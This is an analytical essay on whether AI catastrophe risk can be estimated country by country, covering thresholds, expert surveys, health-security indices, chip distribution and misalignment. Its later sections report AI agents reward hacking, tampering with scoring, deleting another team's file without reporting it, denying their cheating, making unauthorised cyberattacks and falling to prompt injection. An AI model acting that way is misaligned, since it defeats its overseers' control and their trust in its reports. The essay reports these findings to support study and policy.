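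São Tomé and Príncipe has the lowest GDP of any African country, at about $822 million a year. A loss confined to it is therefore unlikely to reach the developers' economic threshold, and even the state laws' $1 billion threshold exceeds its annual output. An attack that cost the country half its GDP, about $411 million, would count only under the 5% rule, which sets the threshold there at about $41 million.

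For countries with a GDP above $20 billion, the state laws' $1 billion threshold is lower, and therefore stricter, than the 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues propose. In Kenya, $1 billion is less than 1% of GDP. But the laws count damage to or loss of property, so they might not count the wages and trade that a country loses when its payment system stops working.

The two laws also cover only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The RAISE Act's definition doesn't restrict where the victims live, so a disaster in Kenya could count if the model falls under the act. The 3,000 deaths from faulty dosing advice probably wouldn't, because the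 assistant did none of these things. The deaths would meet OpenAI's threshold, but its framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks, and tests for those dangers might not reveal a dosing error.

Evidence alone doesn't settle where to set the threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries before lawmakers lowered the figure to 50. Ireri and colleagues say that the right percentage of GDP is debatable too. For very small countries, 5% of GDP may be too low to show that a loss is beyond recovery. São Tomé's threshold would be $41 million, which is less than the budget of the Gates and OpenAI programme. In a large country, a disaster could ruin one province without reaching the national threshold.

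The choice of threshold affects decisions because developers use evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. Ireri and colleagues want developers to adopt relative thresholds and to test their systems under conditions found in poorer countries. A developer following this advice might test an AI medical assistant in Swahili, over an unreliable connection and with an overworked nurse, before offering it to clinics in Kenya.

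### Disasters below the world threshold

Defenders of a single worldwide figure can accept all this and still object that these disasters are too small to affect it. The LEAP survey's definition of catastrophe requires about 830 million deaths, more than 250,000 times the 3,000 in the dosing example. Even a $200 billion loss that ruined Kenya would be less than 0.2% of annual world output.

One reply is that regional disasters can spread. How much this matters depends on how often they do, which nobody has measured. If a country has a 20% chance of a severe AI disaster, and one in 100 such disasters grows into a worldwide catastrophe, that country adds 0.2 percentage points to the worldwide figure. If only one in 10,000 does, it adds 0.002 points.

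The existing evidence mainly shows that a local disaster could spread. Liu and colleagues draw on the history of collapsed civilisations and on theories of complex systems, in which a small disturbance can cause a seemingly stable system to collapse. They argue that formerly separate societies now form one connected system, so a collapse that would once have stayed local might now spread. But because those older societies were less connected, we can't use their history to estimate how often a modern disaster would spread. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the UN's disaster-risk office that used published research and expert surveys to identify hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes, but such a list doesn't show how often they would escalate. The research on cascading failures that Ireri and colleagues cite concerns connections between services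 such as power and transport in cities, and a failure would have to spread much further to get from one country to the rest of the world.

The events that Ireri and colleagues use to set their death threshold suggest that most national disasters stay within their region. These events were the Tigray War, Boko Haram's attack on the Nigerian town of Baga, and the crises in Côte d'Ivoire and Burundi. Some sent refugees or violence across borders, but none caused a worldwide catastrophe. Four cases can't rule out rare escalation, however, and there is much stronger evidence that contagious diseases spread worldwide, as Covid-19 did. If an AI-designed virus first appeared in a country with few laboratories, late detection there would endanger everyone else.

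The argument from spread also doesn't necessarily support protecting the most vulnerable countries first. A disaster is more likely to spread from a major port or financial centre than from a small, isolated economy, so a funder worried about worldwide collapse might protect Singapore before São Tomé, even though São Tomé would find it harder to recover.

Governments answer for their own populations, so they have a reason to act even if a disaster would never cross a border. But their options are limited. Abungu and colleagues point out that people can get around a national ban on an AI service with a virtual private network, and that the data centres running the service may be abroad. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI by the end of 2024. They recommend that these countries form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to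 consider the Global South's specific risks. A government can also set conditions for the AI systems that its own hospitals and agencies buy.

Some precautions would make sense without AI. A clinic that loses power every week needs a better supply whether or not it uses an AI assistant, so evidence of vulnerability may not change what a health ministry should do. The amplification test helps identify when such evidence would change the decision. A thousand nurses working independently are unlikely to make the same dosing mistake in the same week, but they might if they all followed one assistant. A ministry with few spare staff to catch such errors could introduce the assistant a few districts at a time, while a country with more doctors and pharmacists might safely move faster.

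## The case against regional probabilities, and how country measures have performed

A health ministry deciding how fast to introduce an AI assistant has to judge how dangerous it would be in the country's clinics, but sceptics doubt that anyone can put a useful number on such dangers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case against numerical estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their argument concerns human extinction, so it applies less directly to smaller disasters. But if they are right about the worldwide figure, a separate figure for each region would be even harder to defend.

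### No reference class, theory or track record

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events (a reference class), as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes judgement, and for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the related argument that nobody can even list all the ways in which frontier AI might cause a catastrophe.

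A good theory can let us estimate how likely an event is even when nobody has observed one. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts happen by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small ones. AI risk depends on technological progress and on what governments do, which no comparable theory covers.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

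Forecasters' records on other questions don't settle which of them is right about a rare risk, because someone could exaggerate such a risk ten-thousandfold without it showing in their record. Narayanan and Kapoor compared two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They calculated that being 95% sure the first forecaster would have the better score would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy.

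Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these forecasts in public policy. They argue that when a government restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification, which the forecasts can't provide. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, presumably including foundations. They think governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

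Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, also gives no probabilities. It recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. Resilience depends heavily on national systems such as hospitals and power grids, so a government following this advice would need to know its country's weaknesses even without a probability.

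Readers raised two good points in the comments on the 2024 essay. One argued that people who can't estimate the risk also can't be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI would increase it. Another observed that a policy decision depends on how much an action would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Regional figures don't measure it either, so a funder who knew that Kenya's risk was 5% still wouldn't know how much a grant could reduce it.

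### How splitting an estimate can add error

For its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute published six median expert forecasts of AI catastrophe, one for each combination of two scenarios and three dates. Doing the same for 195 countries would require 1,170 forecasts, and forecasters would have less evidence and less time for each.

Separate national estimates are useful only when the real differences between countries are large compared with the errors in the estimates. Suppose that the risk is 1% in one country and 2% in its neighbour. A single estimate of 1.4% for both would be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 in each case. Separate estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of ten would be much less accurate, and would put the two countries in the right order only about 58% of the time. But if one country's risk were ten times the other's, and the estimates were typically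 wrong by a factor of two, the order would be right about 99% of the time. These calculations assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

A funder who chooses the country with the highest estimate will also often choose one whose risk the forecasters happened to exaggerate. Statisticians correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average, and they move noisy estimates further. If national risks typically differ from the average by a factor of two, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, a country estimated at ten times the average would be corrected to only about 1.2 times the average. With this correction, splitting the worldwide probability by country should do no harm on average, but a difference that small would rarely change a decision.

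Dividing the chance of a worldwide catastrophe among the countries where it might begin can also make forecasts harder to score, because most of the resulting probabilities will be much smaller than the total. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, if the second forecaster's minimum were 0.1% instead of 1%, exposing her exaggeration with the logarithmic score would take 10,000 times as many forecasts. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check because such events are more common.

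### Australia's AI Legislation Stress Test

An Australian survey tried to estimate the risk of such smaller disasters in one country. The charity Good Ancestors published its AI Legislation Stress Test in August 2025, after asking 64 experts in fields including AI, law and national security about five threats. They estimated how likely each was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years and, separately, how severe the harm would be if it happened. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives the scale of harm:

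| Level of harm | Deaths | Economic cost (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Under $20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | $20 million–$200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | $200 million–$2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | $2 billion–$20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over $20 billion |

Two of the threats involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Such an agent might do its task badly, or it might competently pursue a goal that the user never gave it. The others are people removing the safeguards from open-weight models, AI giving people access to dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons or cyberattacks, and a laboratory losing control of a model. The table gives the share of experts who agreed with each statement:

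| Threat | At least moderate harm is likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Harm would be significant or worse if it occurred | Government measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

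The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports the panel's estimates for its two priority threats. The experts put the chance of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years. If it occurred, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance, and their median severity rating for it was catastrophic.

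The 40–50% likelihoods for AI misuse in Australia cover any harm that is at least moderate, for which nine deaths or A$20 million in damage would be enough. They are not the chance of losing hundreds of people. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary software has already exceeded the financial threshold. It cites Australian losses of more than A$1 billion, at least 50 times that threshold, from a faulty update by the US company CrowdStrike in July 2024.

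The results also can't show whether Australia is at greater risk than any other country, because the panel assessed only Australia. The Strategist compares the likelihood and consequences of loss of control with those of pandemics, using Britain's national risk assessment as a benchmark. But analysts have evidence about pandemics from past outbreaks, whereas the figure for loss of control is purely expert opinion.

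Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) uses the survey to argue for one. People who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a panel, though the campaigning doesn't make the survey's answers wrong.

The survey is better evidence of how the threats rank than of how large they are, because someone who exaggerates every risk can still rank them correctly. The panel thought unreliable agents were the most likely to cause harm and loss of control was the most likely to be catastrophic. An Australian minister could use these rankings to decide which gaps in the law to examine first, without trusting the percentages.

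### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues' framework assesses a country without estimating the probability of an attack. They sort indicators into three categories and apply them to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks:

| Category | Meaning | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services, population health, state capacity |
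| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it | Emergency services, medical stockpiles, number of cybersecurity professionals |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term | Training of future cybersecurity staff, infrastructure standards, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

They tried the framework on Australia using public data, and the results were mixed. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its infant mortality was 3.2 deaths per 1,000 births, below the OECD average of 4.0. Cyberattacks had affected 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees, against an OECD average of 19.5%. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024.

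Gandhi and colleagues didn't attempt an overall score because the trial was exploratory, meant mainly to find out what data existed and what problems would arise. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no matching assessments of other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia's results were good enough. An overall score would also require them to decide how many hospital beds make up for a poorly defended government network, and past shocks offer little evidence to guide that choice.

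Even without a score, the trial identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and more cybersecurity staff. Australia could make these improvements without knowing whether it is safer than Canada.

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could use the framework to adjust their safeguards to each country's resilience. But a developer that relaxed its safeguards in a country with excellent cybersecurity would increase the risk to other countries, because attackers can misuse AI to target hospitals abroad.

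They left out loss of control because researchers hadn't defined it well enough to assess how well a society could deal with it. For biological threats, they relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, a country ranking that had already been tested by a real pandemic.

### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the index in late 2019, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain second with 77.9.

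Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index's ranks with pandemic results in 36 OECD countries up to May 15, 2020. They ranked each country's performance by cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, weighted equally.

| Country | Worldwide rank in the 2019 index | Covid-19 deaths per million | Performance rank out of 36 |
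|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 260 | 32 |
| Britain | 2 | 495 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 326 | 36 |
| Australia | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| South Korea | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 4 | 1 |

Countries with better index ranks generally performed worse (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.41). The performance ranking was crude, however. New Zealand's recovery rate was an impossible 124%, and Norway's was 0.4%, probably because of how each country recorded recoveries. But other researchers also found that the index performed poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found no useful correlation between the index and either deaths or how quickly countries detected the disease. According to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, Jamaica and Fiji had virtually eliminated the virus by June 2020 despite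 ranking among the least prepared countries.

The early comparisons had two serious flaws. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, so countries with older populations would have had more deaths even with equally good responses. Richer countries also counted a larger share of their dead. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries reported about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. At those rates, if two regions had each lost 1,000 people, the richer one would have reported about 750 deaths and the other about 90, so the richer one would have appeared to have more than eight times as many.

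The results also depended on when death rates were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in Britain and the major EU countries, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both flaws. They covered 183 countries and used excess deaths, which a PHCC briefing defines as deaths above the number expected in normal times. According to the GHS Index website, better-prepared countries generally had lower death rates.

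The 2024 study reached a similar conclusion after adjusting for national income. For every 10% increase in a country's score, its age-adjusted death rate was 15.7% lower 100 days into the pandemic and 10.3% lower after 300 days, although the second result was borderline. The study mainly used the index's 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic began, so it wasn't a clean test of the 2019 ranking. One of the study's authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

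The index may appear successful largely because it separates richer countries from poorer ones. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher scores in the index's 2021 edition were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the index may measure a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among similar countries.

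A funder choosing between Germany and Nigeria might therefore learn something from such an index, although they could learn much of it from national income. The index would help less with a choice between Kenya and Ghana. Covid-19 caused millions of deaths, and researchers still took years to work out whether countries with higher scores had more deaths or fewer. An AI risk index would be even harder to validate, because there are not yet any outcomes from an AI catastrophe to test it against.

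### What recorded AI incidents measure

Scientists can estimate the risk of large asteroids from small impacts. Estimating a country's AI risk from its past small AI failures in the same way would require countries to record those failures similarly. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't find any documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government, even though Australia keeps good records in many other areas.

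Stronger states may record fewer AI failures, the opposite of the pattern that the Covid-19 figures might suggest. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with higher state capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu's explanation is that efficient administrations absorb and correct mistakes internally, so fewer of them become public.

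If one country has 100 AI failures and 30% become public, its record will contain 30. A second country with 40 failures, 90% of them public, will have 36 on record and look more dangerous. Researchers could correct Covid-19 death counts for under-reporting because they could also estimate total deaths, but they have no equivalent estimate of total AI failures. Niu calls the comparison a "plausibility probe". The same pattern would also appear if capable governments actually had fewer failures. Until researchers can separate these explanations, a low incident count is weak evidence that a country is safe.

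### Rankings, ranges and local knowledge

Decision-makers can often manage without a precise probability. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts don't have to ask experts for probabilities, and recommends other tools for dealing with uncertainty. One simple method is to calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost.

Suppose a health ministry could spend $2 million on generators and staff training that would prevent $100 million in losses if an AI-assisted attack shut down its hospitals. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above 2%. If experts' estimates ranged from 5% to 40%, the ministry could go ahead without settling the disagreement. If they ranged from 0.1% to 10%, it would need better evidence or a cheaper precaution.

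A ranking of countries can also be more reliable than the estimates behind it. The earlier calculation, in which noisy estimates ordered two countries correctly only 58% of the time, assumed that the errors were independent. But many errors in AI forecasting are shared across countries. Someone who overestimates future AI capabilities will probably overestimate the risk in every country, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

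Ireri and colleagues, who developed the Africa-focused framework for severe AI risks, propose combining two kinds of expertise. AI specialists would judge what a system could do, and local experts would judge the consequences. In an invented example, AI specialists put the chance of an attack capable of disabling a country's mobile payment system at 5–20%, and they think that two countries are equally likely targets. Local experts then estimate how likely such an attack would be to stop payments for more than a week:

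| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a capable attack | 5–20% | 5–20% |
| Chance that it stops payments for more than a week | 10–50% | 1–5% |
| Combined risk | 0.5–10% | 0.05–1% |

The combined ranges are wide and overlap slightly, but Country A's risk is 2 to 50 times Country B's. The AI specialists' disagreement doesn't affect this comparison, because the chance of an attack is the same in both countries. A funder could reasonably look at Country A first.

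This approach also partly answers the complaint about reference classes. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, but engineers and bank managers have experience of power cuts, network failures and ordinary cyberattacks. They can use that experience to estimate the effects of an attack, even if they know little about AI. They could still be wrong if AI allowed attackers to disable the backup systems at the same time. The ranking could also change if criminals preferred Country B because its banks held more money. But local experts would have nothing to add about a superintelligence capable of killing everyone.

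## Misalignment: where dangerous systems come from

Local knowledge offers no protection against a superintelligence that could kill everyone, but it would still matter where developers built it. A government can inspect or close a laboratory on its own territory but has much less control over one abroad. Weaker misaligned systems could also do damage limited to one place. For example, an AI agent told to free up storage at a hospital might delete patients' records. Misalignment risk could therefore vary by place of origin, place of harm, or both.

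### Where the chips are and who controls them

Frontier models need so much compute that the location of AI chips roughly indicates where new models could come from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. A GPU cluster is a large number of linked GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

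Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Figures for ownership look slightly different again:

| What the figure measures | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
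| Performance of GPU clusters in the country | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022 that ended up in the country | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute that the country's companies own | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

The 15% and 10% figures come from datasets that cover different things, so the difference between them isn't evidence that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that the Chinese cluster figures are lower bounds, since they include only verified systems.

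The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling could raise China's share considerably. By the end of 2025, companies had bought computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, so China's known share was a little over 1 million. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million more, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest figure would raise it to about 13%.

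Chip ownership also doesn't show who trains models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from its competitor xAI. Tennessee officials have some control over the site and xAI could end the contract, but Anthropic decides how to train and test its models.

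The host, owner and user can also be in different countries. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 plans to build a vast campus and operate it with several US companies. If a French developer rented chips there to train a dangerous system, the system would come from France in one sense and the Emirates in another. A regulator would want to know who could stop the training, while a funder of safety research would want to know who was designing the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a country can affect who builds frontier AI without building any itself.

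A country's share of the world's compute doesn't measure its share of the risk. China has just over 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total, but Epoch thinks Anthropic was using roughly that much at the end of 2025. China's chips are spread across many companies, so no single Chinese developer necessarily has that much. Even so, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. If a new capability made misalignment catastrophic, that lag would delay the danger from Chinese laboratories by less than a year.

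The gap could widen. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Even if these forecasts are imprecise, a new frontier system is far more likely to come from the United States or China than from Kenya. That difference is large enough to act on for a funder who wants to influence how developers train such systems. Open-weight models reduce it somewhat, because a team in Nairobi could retrain an existing model with far less compute than its original developer needed.

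### Shared mechanisms and failure rates

People in many countries use the same model once it is released, and it might fail more often in some countries than in others. Ireri and colleagues, who cover misalignment in their work on severe AI risks in Africa, argue that no kind of misalignment is unique to the continent.

Their argument starts with how training works. Training searches for the model settings that score best on some measure of success, and the mathematics of that search is the same in every region. The danger of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, is also the same. For example, a model rewarded for passing a software test might alter the test.

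Developers everywhere also use the same basic designs, such as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each design favours some patterns over others, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose an AI medical assistant learned from records of well-stocked clinics, where the standard drug was always the best available treatment. It might have learned to recommend that drug whether or not it was in stock, and nobody would notice until a clinic without the drug used the assistant.

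African and Western conditions differ most in the data. Ireri and colleagues treat every dataset as a partial sample of all human behaviour, so African and Western data overlap in many ways and differ in others. A mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use it, known as distributional shift, can reveal faults the model already had. The researchers argue that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, doesn't create a new class of misalignment either. On this view, a language with little training data or a clinic with unusual shortages exposes a general failure.

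This is convincing about the kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that failures are equally common everywhere. A tyre with a weak seam has the same defect everywhere but bursts more often on hot roads. Ireri and colleagues accept that African conditions may trigger failures that other settings don't, and that the consequences may be worse there.

In recent experiments, a model's surroundings strongly affected whether it cheated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

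The effect also lasted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest.

Vaid didn't compare countries or languages, so the experiments give no reason to expect more cheating in Lagos than in London. But they show that the same mechanism can produce failures at very different rates. The conditions that affect those rates may vary more between organisations than between countries. For example, a Lagos bank that keeps its agents apart could be safer than a London bank that lets hundreds share a message board.

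Countries differ more clearly in how well people can detect and control a misaligned system. Ireri and colleagues point out that a poor internet connection can prevent a supervisor from controlling an AI agent, and that power cuts can disable containment or warning systems. They recommend designs that stay safe without constant human supervision.

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one of every 1,000 tasks, wherever people use it. If supervisors stop 99% of these attempts in one country and 80% in another, the second country will have 20 times as many harmful actions for the same number of tasks. The risk differs by where the harm occurs, even though the model and its faults are identical. A ministry in the second country would have good reason to restrict what the agent can do without approval.

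If one missed attempt could endanger the whole world, everyone would benefit from testing models under the least familiar conditions. Ireri and colleagues put the price of leading commercial models at $10 or more per million output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. At $10, 50 million tokens of test answers would cost $500. Staff, input and repeated tests would add to the cost, but a funder could still pay for tests in Hausa partly to find faults that would also affect users in London.

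Testing in more languages would also help against misuse. Ireri and colleagues give the example of a model whose safeguards fail in some languages or against unusual requests, so that someone could use it to design a toxic agent. They present this as misalignment, but most of the danger belongs under misuse because it depends on a person who intends harm.

### Differences between models from the same country

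The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to misalignment, because models from the same country behave differently. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

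| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models come from American companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok do. Faisal notes that the results are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in the table may therefore mean little, though chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Google's two models.

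The Chinese models all cheated much more than the best American models but less than the worst. Faisal gives scores of 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models in the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists open models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers, but says they did better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

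Whether a developer publishes its model's parameters may be a better guide to risk than the developer's nationality. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, open-weight models were much less resistant to 15 attacks than closed ones. The attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

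In that test the American open-weight model did worse than the Chinese one. Google's newest models were among the best, although several of them had cheated far more often than OpenAI's. Prompt injection tests measure how easily an outsider can hijack an agent, not whether the agent has goals of its own, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. A single safety rating for a developer would hide these differences, and a single rating for its country would hide more of them.

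Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. It counted as cheating any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and used another AI model to search the records for examples. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models in the study cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. The institute describes its rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

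Newer models aren't always better behaved. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. These results are a reason to judge each release separately, but they don't show that OpenAI fixed the problem, because the two tests measured different behaviour.

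Cheating on a file-storage task is much less serious than a catastrophe, but there is some evidence of a connection. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The danger also depends on what a model can do and how widely people use it. A model that cheats in 1% of 100 million tasks cheats a million times, twice as many as a model that cheats in 50% of 1 million tasks.

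Given these results, a hospital buying an AI agent should compare individual models rather than choose between American and Chinese ones, because an American model might cheat in fewer than 1% of runs or in more than 60%. A funder who wants to reduce misalignment at its source should likewise look at which developers have the weakest safeguards and the most capable systems.

### Legal duties before release

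Countries still matter because governments make the rules that developers have to follow. Those rules may need to apply before a model goes on sale, because a law that covered only products on the market would come too late to prevent incidents during testing. The AI Security Institute describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents undergoing tests carried out unauthorised cyber activity against real outside systems.

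The United States has most of the world's AI compute but no comprehensive federal AI law, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. In January 2025 the White House revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety, and the main federal framework for managing AI risks remains voluntary. States have filled part of the gap. The table compares their laws with those of the European Union and China:

| Jurisdiction | Main duties on developers | Does the law cover internal testing? |
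|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks | Disputed |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a framework for assessing whether frontier models have capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Originally, keep a detailed safety and testing protocol before deployment; from January 2027, follow rules closer to California's | Partly, through the same definition of catastrophic risk |
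| China (2023 measures) | Assess the security of certain public generative AI services and register their algorithms | No, if the developer doesn't offer the system to the public |

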